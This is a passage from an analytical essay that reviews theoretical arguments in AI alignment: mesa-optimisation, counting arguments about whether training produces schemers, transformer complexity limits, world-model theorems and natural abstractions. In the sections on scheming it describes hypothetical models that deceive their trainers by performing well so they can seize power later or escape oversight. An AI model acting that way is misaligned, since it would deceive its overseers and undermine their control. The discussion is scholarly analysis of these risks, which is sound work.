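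Another commenter objected that people want certain things to stay true indefinitely, which is different from reaching one good state, and that a real superintelligence would keep modifying itself. The author asked for a definition of superintelligence, and the commenter described a system that beats ten billion humans at everything by a wide margin. The author pointed out that such a system would also be better than humans at refraining from AI research. The commenter came to accept a similar but simpler argument, that a very capable system can choose not to act, and a system that does nothing makes nothing worse. This argument doesn't need a table, but it reduces "aligned" to little more than harmless.

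So the post can refute the claim that no possible program would produce good outcomes. But people who call alignment impossible often mean that nobody could build or check such a program, or that the existence of any superintelligence makes some disasters likely. The table has no bearing on either claim. If the states are ranked in reverse, the same five steps also prove that a program exists that brings about the worst state people could reach.

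### From "can implement" to "does implement"

Yao tries to prove that any network complex enough to be useful is full of inputs at which a tiny change drastically alters its behaviour. The central theorem has three premises. The first is that almost every smooth function is dense with such points, which Yao attributes to Whitney's theorem on singularities. The second is that real tasks require functions of this kind. Yao's evidence for this is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly to change a network's answer. The third is that universal approximators can approximate these unstable functions too. Yao then argues that because a useful system must be *able* to approximate unstable functions, it must *exhibit* dense failures.

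The universality of an architecture does not imply that a trained network is unstable, because universality concerns all the functions the architecture can represent, and a trained network has only one setting of the weights. The same architecture can also represent $f(x) = x$, which is stable. Polynomials are universal too, so the same reasoning would imply that every polynomial is unstable, including straight lines.

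Yao also gives a probabilistic version of the argument, which has two errors. It says that large enough networks can come arbitrarily close to every smooth function, and that almost all smooth functions have dense catastrophes, so a randomly chosen large network almost certainly has them too. But networks can approximate these functions without sharing their properties. Rational numbers come arbitrarily close to every real number, and almost all real numbers are irrational, but no rational number is. The premise about smooth functions is also wrong as stated. Whitney showed that a typical smooth map from a plane to a plane has singularities only along curves, which are not dense in the plane.

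For ReLU networks, Yao counts the boundaries where units switch on or off as the catastrophes, and calculates that a network with 100 units and two inputs is catastrophically unstable over more than 40% of its input space. At such a boundary, however, the slope may change but the output doesn't jump. Take the pair of units

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-x) = x - b.$$

The boundary $b$ has no effect on the output. Averaging a hundred such pairs with different values of $b$ and adding a constant gives a network with 200 units and 100 boundaries that computes $f(x) = x$. Yao's limit on safe complexity, where complexity is the number of units or weights, is about 0.00003 in the worked example. Even a network with a single weight of zero would count as unsafe, which shows that something has gone wrong.

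The paper also makes a claim about trained networks, which is the right kind of premise. It concerns the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a network's output changes when its *weights* change. Yao claims that in networks that perform well on real tasks, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is typically a million to a hundred million times the smallest, and that this guarantees unstable behaviour. For this pattern, Yao cites a 2019 paper by Karakida, Akaho and Amari, but that paper analyses networks with random weights, so it can't show that learning a complex task causes the pattern.

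Even if trained networks all have such matrices, a finished network's weights stay fixed while its inputs vary. Consider a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with uncorrelated inputs centred on zero, where the standard deviation of $x_1$ is a thousand times that of $x_2$. With ordinary Gaussian noise, its Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue ratio of a million. Yet the function is a plane, and small changes in the input cause small changes in the output.

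Adversarial examples are better evidence of instability in trained networks, and they don't depend on universal approximation. But they count against Yao's premise about real tasks. If an alteration nobody can see changes the network's answer for a picture of a cat, the target function's answer is still "cat", so the network has departed from the target.

Yao concedes that training is biased towards locally stable regions that perform well on the training data, but adds that this does not guarantee stability elsewhere. That worry is reasonable, but it is much weaker than a proof that failures are dense in every useful network. The corollaries depend on the stronger claim, including one that any system able to interpret universal approximators completely must itself be uninterpretable. An argument of this form would work if the task itself required instability, as parity does, since every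 network that computes parity is sensitive to every bit.

### What *Risks from Learned Optimization* claims

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective may differ from the training objective. In their example, every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in those mazes, but they behave differently when the doors are blue.

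The argument that training could produce an optimiser rests partly on existence proofs. Engineers had built TreeQN, an agent that plans by searching a tree of future states, and one can imagine a sufficiently expressive network learning a similar algorithm. Other researchers had shown that recurrent networks can learn optimisation procedures. Evolution produced human brains, which pursue goals other than spreading genes. Hubinger and colleagues call that last case an existence proof only "to some extent", and say that the analogy would not hold up under intense scrutiny.

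They then argue separately about when training would *favour* such a model. Suppose that an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a model that does $x$ bits of search for itself, and divide the rest among heuristics for the $N$ situations. The total applied to each situation is

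$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Take $P = 100$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$. With two kinds of situation, the best choice is $x = 1$, which gives 50.5 bits, compared with 50 without internal search. With ten kinds, the best choice is $x = 5$, which gives 12.5 bits, compared with 10. With twenty, it is $x = 10$, which gives 10 bits, compared with 5. Internal search becomes more worthwhile as the environment becomes more varied.

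This toy model assumes that training finds the best way to divide its effort. Hubinger and colleagues recognise that it might not, and call this problem *reachability*. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach a mesa-optimiser only if performance keeps roughly improving along the way. But a search algorithm may not help at all until many of its parts are in place. They therefore leave open how likely training is to produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and use existence only to argue that it could. They say that the systems of 2019 did not produce any.

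### Counting schemers

Counting is one way to argue from "SGD could produce a schemer" to "SGD probably would". Carlsmith's example is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within an episode of training. If it isn't a schemer, it needs a fairly specific goal to do well: gold coins, something closely correlated with gold coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, and any of these goals would give it a reason to collect the coins for now, provided that performing well is a good way to gain power later. So there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

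Carlsmith calls the direct inference from "there are more models of this kind" to "training probably produces one" the *strict* counting argument, and doesn't rely on it much. The argument assumes that SGD picks uniformly among individual models. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio tells us little about where he ate. Similarly, most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but that doesn't show that nobody can build a car. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the reasoning to a creationist argument that chance could not have found a working protein because hardly any of the possible sequences function.

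Carlsmith also shows that a lopsided count can matter very little. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, a hundred steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have a million. But the halvings have to separate schemers from non-schemers. Both kinds of model get high reward by assumption, so training can separate them only if scheming has some disadvantage or SGD has some other bias between them. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning a schemer must do could be such a disadvantage.

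Carlsmith is persuaded by a *hazy* counting argument. A model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training won't select a schemer. Carlsmith admits that this argument is unprincipled and informal. The number of ways still matters, because a narrower hypothesis, such as that a model performs well only to get its developers a pay rise, would be much less plausible.

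Belrose and Pope reply with a parody, which concludes that we should expect SGD to produce a function that fails on new data. Its premise is that functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere, like the fifteen impostors that matched parity on twelve strings, far outnumber those that generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the training data perfectly. Almost all of them are useless on new problems, yet the network generalised. The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, but they usually generalise better.

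Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. An ordinary network scored 98.5%, and many of the poisoned ones were close to it in weight space. Since the architecture can represent these bad functions, something about ordinary training must explain why it avoids them.

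Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. In Bertrand's paradox, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint.

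Their parody defeats the strict argument as applied to functions. It doesn't justify their own estimate that scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less, because removing a reason to expect something isn't evidence against it. They base that estimate on claims about SGD's biases, which need to be tested separately. One such claim is that SGD tends to find functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change. They point out that a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it can escape.

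### The replies

Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the ways of implementing each function rather than the functions themselves, and that simple functions have more implementations. If a network is a file of 100 bits, a simple rule that takes up 20 bits leaves 80 that can be anything, so $2^{80}$ files implement it. Memorising the training data takes up 60 bits and leaves 40, some of which may determine the answers to new questions. There may therefore be billions of memorising functions, but together they have only $2^{40}$ files. A randomly chosen file that fits the data almost certainly contains the rule, so counting implementations predicts that networks generalise.

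Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, applied this to goals. He argued that it takes fewer bits to specify that a model has *some* goal than that its goal is helpfulness. If the goal is left unspecified, whatever happens to be in that part of memory determines it. On this view, counting and simplicity are the same consideration, and both favour schemers, although Byrnes grants that deception requires extra computation, which counts against them. The argument assumes that the model has something like a slot for a goal, which Belrose and Pope deny. They regard talk of an AI's goals as a way of summarising its behaviour. The argument also assumes that training tends to favour models with shorter descriptions in some language. Hubinger would be happy to count over the actual weights, but doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do so effectively.

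The same discussion covered an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, even though a vast number of policies would have fitted those episodes and ignored coins elsewhere. Byrnes replied that this agent was far too simple to scheme. A more capable model could pass every such episode whatever its goal, so the same fix may not work for it.

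Carlsmith's reply defends the hazy version of the counting argument. If Bob went golfing in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, that is evidence that he likes golf, but it is little evidence about where he ate. Likewise, if SGD avoids overfitting, that shows it is biased toward some kind of model, but one would still have to show that non-schemers are of that kind. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about SGD's biases would quickly outweigh any count.

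### What turns a count into a probability

A count needs a *measure*, a rule that assigns a size to each set of possibilities. Carlsmith also notes the need for one, since the space of goals seems infinite. For networks, the natural candidate is the probability distribution from which training draws the starting weights.

The probability of a learned function depends heavily on the chosen measure, even for a single step unit with two inputs. Suppose the training data are 00, 01 and 10, all with the answer 0. Two functions fit: one that always outputs 0, and AND, which outputs 1 only for 11. If we weight the functions equally, each has probability one half. If we instead draw the two weights and the bias from a standard normal distribution and keep only the draws that fit the data, about 95% compute the constant function and 5% compute AND. Reducing the standard deviation of the bias to a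 tenth lowers AND's share to about 0.3%, with the same architecture and data.

These percentages are exact probabilities for one training procedure, which is to draw weights at random until some of them fit. Gradient descent does something else, so a second premise has to connect the measure to training. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of starting weights, and let $T(\theta)$ be the trained weights that gradient descent reaches from $\theta$ (with the order of the data fixed). Then

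$$\Pr(\text{trained model has property } A) = \mu\big(\{\theta : T(\theta) \text{ has } A\}\big).$$

This is the share of *starting points* that lead to $A$, which can be very different from the share of all networks that have $A$. For example, a bowl-shaped loss has a single minimum with zero volume, yet gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges to it from every starting point.

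There is some evidence for a connection. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that SGD approximates randomly sampling networks that fit the data, and that random starting weights are more likely to produce simpler functions. This would help explain why SGD doesn't overfit. But a simple function may not be the intended one. If the intended function in the two-input example was AND, random draws that fit the data are wrong 95% of the time.

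Applying any of this to scheming would also require a way to tell which settings of the weights produce schemers. Training performance can't distinguish them, because a schemer, by definition, performs well in training.

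## Theorems that hold for every model

We can learn little about a trained network by counting possible networks unless we also have a premise about what gradient descent tends to find. Impossibility and necessity theorems don't need that premise, because they cover every setting of the weights or every system with a given behaviour. They apply to a particular model only if it meets their other assumptions, some of which are far from how people build and use models.

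### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer turns an input of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) into $n$ lists of numbers, one for each position, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and then a small ReLU network processes each position separately. A computer can process all the positions at the same time but must run the layers in order, so a model with 60 layers takes 60 sequential steps regardless of the input's length.

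This resembles a shallow threshold circuit, which consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with fixed depth and at most polynomially many gates as the input grows. Parity is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, and the hand-built parity network is essentially such a circuit. Its depth doesn't depend on the number of bits, and each hidden unit checks whether at least $k$ bits are on, which a majority gate with some constant inputs can also do.

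*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that transformers are no more powerful than these circuits. If the number of layers is fixed and every number in the computation has on the order of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input positions, then any yes-or-no problem that a transformer can solve in one pass is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit, piece by piece. Since each number is a short string of bits, small circuits can multiply and compare them. Attention is harder because it averages over $n$ positions, but majority gates can do this in a fixed depth. Each layer of the transformer becomes a fixed number of layers of gates, so the whole circuit has a fixed depth. The weights are constants in this circuit, so the proof works for every setting of them.

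The shallow threshold circuits in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ can add, multiply and sort, but problems that seem to require many steps in sequence may be beyond them. One such problem is evaluating a circuit from a written description of its gates and inputs, which an ordinary computer does gate by gate in polynomial time. If $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits could do this, they could solve every problem that is solvable in polynomial time. Another is following five cups through a long list of swaps and saying where each one ends up, which is outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. Most complexity theorists expect that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ excludes both problems, but nobody has proved it. So the theorem that transformers stay within $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is unconditional, but the conclusion that they can't solve these problems depends on unproved assumptions.

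### How reasoning steps lift the limit

Current language models usually write intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, and read it back before answering. Every new token passes through all the layers, so a model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can take 60,000 sequential steps. In the cup problem, it can write down the order of the cups after each swap. To work out the next order, it then needs only the last order it wrote and the next swap in the list.

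How much this helps depends on how the number of reasoning steps grows with the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the following results for transformers whose precision is on the order of $\log n$ bits:

| Reasoning steps for an input of length $n$ | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or on the order of $\log n$ | Nothing outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
| On the order of $n$ | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
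| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The two middle rows assume an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the positions with the highest score.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. To imitate one, for each step the transformer writes a token that records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out what the machine would read next. It adds up the past movements to get the machine's current position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and takes the symbol written then.

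The result that $\log n$ steps don't help is an impossibility theorem, but the result that polynomially many steps are enough for any polynomial-time problem is only an existence theorem. It doesn't show that training finds a transformer that writes the right steps.

### When the limit applies to a deployed model

The theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't determine what a model can do at any particular length. A fixed number of layers can handle very long inputs. In the cup problem, a network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps, and eighteen for 262,144. If two layers can do each round, a transformer with 36 layers can follow all 262,144 swaps in one pass. That is longer than the 256,000-token limit that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example for real models. The theorem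 would still hold for this network, but the limit it implies would be beyond any input the model accepts.

Precision matters in a similar way. To average equally over $n$ positions, attention must give each one a weight of $1/n$. With a fixed number of bits, this weight rounds to zero once $n is large enough. Transformers with fixed precision can therefore solve only problems in $\mathrm{AC}^0$, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. This class excludes parity. In 2020 Michael Hahn had proved directly that transformers cannot compute parity on long inputs if each attention head looks at only one position. But eighteen bits are enough to count past 256,000, so this limit may not matter in practice either. The $\mathrm{TC}^0$ result doesn't cover transformers with unlimited precision, because a single number could then hold the whole input.

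The theorem is also about the worst case. To solve a problem in this sense, a transformer must give the right answer for every input of every length. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that is right 99% of the time on the inputs people actually give it, even if the problem is far outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

Even with these qualifications, the theorem can rule out some claims about trained models. Suppose a model with no reasoning steps does well on lists of 50 swaps, and someone concludes that it has learned a procedure for following cups that would work for lists of any length. If the standard conjecture is true, that conclusion is false for every fixed transformer with the stated precision, whatever its training data. The model must have learned something that works only up to some length or only for some lists.

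### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Necessity theorems show that a system must have certain information if it behaves in a certain way. In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the system is an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions, and the information is how its environment responds to those actions. Theorems about natural latents, a proposed formal account of concepts, are meant to show something similar.

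The environment has finitely many states. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is irreversible. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability any agent could achieve. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 60% of the time and $\delta = 0.1$, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

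Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of up to 51 steps, the error bound is $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.11. With 501 steps it is $\sqrt{0.5/450}$, or about 0.03. Even if the agent fails at a rate of 0.9, the error with 501 steps is still at most 0.1. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at 51 steps and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may have no information about that transition.

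The method is to offer the agent a series of either-or goals and see which option it takes. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and the agent will pull it ten times. The agent can either press a red button first and then have the door open at most $k$ times, or press a blue button first and then have it open more than $k$ times. Its first press shows which option it is pursuing. For $k = 2$, the red option succeeds with probability 0.38 and the blue with 0.62. For $k = 3$, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35. An optimal agent therefore presses blue up to $k = 2$ and red from $k = 3$. Dividing this switching point, 3, by the number of pulls gives $3/10$, the correct probability.

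A failure rate of 0.1 changes nothing here, because pressing the wrong button for $k = 2$ or $k = 3$ would reduce the agent's chances by more than 10%. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. More pulls give a more precise estimate, but each pull adds two steps to the goal, one to return to the lever and one for the result, so the accuracy depends on $n$.

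The proof uses only these goals, so the agent doesn't have to succeed at every goal of the same length, but it does have to handle goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues show that transition probabilities can't be estimated from the choices of an agent that is optimal only at choosing which state comes next. Its choices show which action is at least as likely as the others to produce a desired state, but not how likely. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. The choices are therefore compatible with every value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

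### Experiments and extensions

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked, and with goals built from up to 50 repetitions, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Much longer goals reduced it only to 0.031.

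That floor is about what one would expect given the agents' limited experience. With 10,000 steps and 100 combinations of state and action, an agent sees each combination about 100 times. If the true probability is 0.2, an estimate from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03, so the extraction seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The extraction method had access only to their choices, so this is a fair test of whether it can recover a model known to exist, even when the theorem's premise fails. The result isn't evidence that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

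*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes the theorem's assumptions. It proves that the transition probabilities are still recoverable from an agent that acts at random, which might otherwise hide what it knows, if its failure rate is below one half. At one half the proof fails, because an agent could reach that rate by flipping a coin between the two options every time. The bound is looser than for a deterministic agent. In the example with probability 0.5 and failure rate 0.1, it is about 0.19 at 51 steps and 0.05 at 501. For deterministic agents, the paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between $r$ successes in a row and $s$ failures in a row.

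The same paper extends the result to agents that cannot fully observe their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The goals also have no deadline, so only the first choice requires knowledge. After that, the agent can move at random until it has pulled the lever often enough. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

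Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take a different approach to partial observation. They assume that the environment can return to an earlier situation, which allows repeated tests from the same starting point. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations, which is a more natural conclusion for an agent that never sees the true states. Approximate resets add only a small error.

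*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the premise about failure rates. It proves that if a deterministic agent without memory is not optimal, no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every length. For example, an agent that does 1% worse than the best possible at one step has less than a hundredth of the best possible chance of completing that step 500 times in a row. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds for any fixed $n$. But Richens and colleagues also point out that even a poor agent must have an arbitrarily accurate model if it keeps its failure rate below 1 for long enough goals, and a deterministic agent without memory can meet that condition only if it is optimal.

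Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition, so an agent can pass for the parts of the environment it knows, whatever it does elsewhere. With the probability and failure rate used above, their error bound is about 0.04 at 51 steps and never falls below 0.03, however long the goals are. Their procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can test an agent in a known environment but can't be used to learn about an unknown one from the agent.

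### What "contains" means

Richens and colleagues use "contain" in their title to mean that the transition probabilities can be inferred from the agent's choices. They state that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model for planning or for anything else.

A simple agent shows how large the difference can be. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 25 attempts per goal, each transition has 26 either-or goals, one for each threshold from 0 to 25, which makes 52,000 goals in total. The agent looks up the better first move for each goal in a table, then moves at random after the first step. By Cifuentes's argument, this agent is optimal for every goal in the table, so one can recover all the transition probabilities from it. Yet it can't plan a route, because it never combines one transition with another, which is most of what people want a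 world model for.

The agent in this example would do badly at other goals, and competence at a wider range of tasks makes a mere table less plausible. But that argument is about efficiency and isn't part of the theorem. For a neural network, the theorem implies that the activations across all the goals in the test, taken together, carry enough information to reconstruct the environment. It doesn't imply that the activations for one goal do, since that goal requires only one comparison.

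This limits what the result offers interpretability researchers. They usually look for a map from activations to states of the world and check whether changing the activations changes the behaviour accordingly. Richens and colleagues need only the agent's choices, so their method works on a system whose weights are secret. However, the method can miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, for example because of planning mistakes, and a probe of the activations might find that knowledge.

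The failure rate is also hard to measure in practice. It compares the agent with the best possible agent, and working out how well that agent would do generally requires the transition probabilities. If nobody has modelled a deployed system's environment, checking the premise is about as hard as checking the conclusion.

### The Good Regulator theorem

The idea that competence requires a model goes back at least to Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They consider a system that is in state $s$ with some probability and a regulator that responds with an action $r$. Together these determine an outcome $z$. Regulation is successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy,

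$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and larger if it is less predictable.

Suppose that in some state of the system the regulator varies its response, and that the different responses lead to different outcomes. Shifting its choices towards the outcome that is already more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Any randomness in an optimal regulator therefore makes no difference to the outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator has none. Its action is a function of the system's state, which is the sense in which Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system.

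The title promises much more than this. Consider a heater that switches itself off at 30 degrees:

| Weather | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 30° | 5° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° |

Leaving the heater on gives the same temperature in any weather, so the entropy is zero and the regulator is optimal. Its action is a function of the weather only in the trivial sense that a constant is a function. Richens and colleagues make this objection and conclude that a deterministic policy is no meaningful evidence that an agent has a model. The entropy criterion also ignores that the room is uncomfortably hot. Conant and Ashby acknowledge in the paper that "every" in the title is too strong, since a regulator with unnecessary randomness can be just as successful.

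The heater needs no information because it has only one task. The either-or goals of Richens and colleagues expose what an agent doesn't know because no single choice is right for every threshold $k$.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, obtain a theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what counts as a model. They call a regulator good if, from suitable starting points, it keeps itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about which states its environment might be in, and as updating those beliefs consistently when it receives new input. The beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and another observer might attribute different ones, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features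 of the system. The model may also be trivial. A heater with only one internal state always has the same "belief", that the weather could be anything it can cope with. Virgo and colleagues use this to account for simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. Knowing that a trained network satisfies the theorem therefore tells us very little about what is inside the network.

### Testing trained sequence models for a map

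In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether trained transformers had the world model that their predictions suggested. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City, where the correct world model is the street map. By the usual standards, the models had learned the map, since they nearly always proposed legal turns and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

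Those standards are easier to meet than they seem. If 99 of every 100 intersections allow a driver to go straight on, a model that always predicts "straight on" is right 99% of the time without any map. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared pairs of routes. A model with a map should accept the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, because the same continuations are legal after both. It should also distinguish routes that end at different intersections by identifying continuations that are legal after one but not the other, which usually exist.

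The models did much worse on these tests. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that don't exist. Forced detours also caused many routes to fail, although the models had done very well without them. Models trained on random walks had more coherent maps than those trained on efficient routes, perhaps because efficient routes show little of what happens after a wrong turn. The researchers found similar gaps in models trained on the board game Othello and on logic puzzles.

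None of this contradicts the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the taxi models had learned to reach a destination, while the theorem requires success at compound either-or goals. On a street map every transition probability is 0 or 1, so the error bound is zero, and the extraction method would recover the exact map from any agent with a failure rate below 1 on the relevant goals. If the method finds a street that doesn't exist, the agent must have chosen an option with no chance of success on at least one of those goals. Ordinary routes might never include such a goal, so a model can do very well on them with a wrong map.

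## Natural abstractions: what the theorems assume and prove

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns how much an agent must know about its environment. Two agents could know the same things and still organise them under quite different concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this is less likely than it sounds. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* makes three claims:

1. Most physical systems have small summaries that contain nearly everything about them that matters at a distance.
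2. Many kinds of mind learn the same summaries.
3. People use these summaries too, in everyday thought and language.

Someone standing a few feet from a spinning gear can predict almost everything relevant about it from its position, speed and temperature. The jiggling of a single atom has no effect that anyone could predict at that distance, because physical influences spread locally and pick up noise at every step. The details that survive tend to be those that can be worked out from many different parts of the gear. Its speed, for example, can be worked out from any small patch of metal.

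Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, split the hypothesis into nine claims. One is that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. Otherwise one mind might track a gear's speed and temperature, another only twice the speed plus the temperature, and there would be endless slightly different concepts in between. Another claim is that a general-purpose mind can learn any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant, as an adult who sees snow for the first time quickly picks up the concept. Chan and colleagues also separate the claim that minds converge from the mathematical claim that natural abstractions are functions of information a system stores redundantly. Nearly all the theorems concern the mathematical claim.

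If minds converge, alignment may be easier. In the best case, human values are natural abstractions, so an advanced AI would already represent them and the remaining task would be to make the AI pursue them. Even if human values aren't natural abstractions, the AI would have recognisable versions of many human concepts, which would make it easier to interpret. If minds don't converge, developers may have to deliberately make AIs use human concepts. The hypothesis doesn't imply in either case that an AI would share human goals, since an AI could have an accurate concept of human welfare without caring about it.

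### Two early theorems

Wentworth's *Telephone theorem* is about a chain of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, as in the game where players whisper a message down a line. The information that the $k$th variable carries about the first can't increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it levels off. The theorem shows that the smallest summary of the $k$th variable that keeps all this information also converges.

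Suppose the message is two bits long, and each player passes on the first bit perfectly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time. The second bit is right 55% of the time after ten players and just under 51% of the time after twenty. In the limit, only information about the first bit remains. Wentworth concludes that, in the long run, information is either conserved perfectly or lost. But the theorem doesn't cover the tenth player, who still has a little information about the second bit.

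The *generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem* was meant to show that natural summaries are also mathematically convenient. If we draw a thousand numbers from a bell curve of unknown centre and width, we can learn as much about the curve from their sum and the sum of their squares as from the full list. The classical theorem shows that, under some conditions, only distributions in the exponential family, a well-behaved class, allow such short summaries. Wentworth extended this to variables that depend on one another, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others, and with some exceptions allowed. He then reported a proof connecting the result to natural abstractions, but the proof was wrong. By 2023 he thought there was an 80% chance that the claimed connection was itself false.

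### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) takes a simpler approach. A *latent* is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses in its model to explain what it does observe. For example, let the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium, and let the latent $\Lambda$ be the temperature.

A latent *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once we know its value:

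$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

Finding fast atoms in one chunk is a reason to expect fast atoms in the other, but once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about the second chunk by measuring the first.

A latent is *redundant* if each observable determines it separately, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature. In a simple gas such as helium, an estimate from the average energy of a million atoms is typically off by about 0.08%, while an estimate from one atom is off by about 80%. The temperature is therefore very nearly redundant over large chunks but not over single atoms.

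Each condition is easy to meet alone. The full state of the first chunk mediates, because someone who knows it has nothing more to learn from that chunk. A constant is redundant, because anyone can work it out from any chunk. A *natural latent* has to meet both conditions, as the temperature approximately does.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

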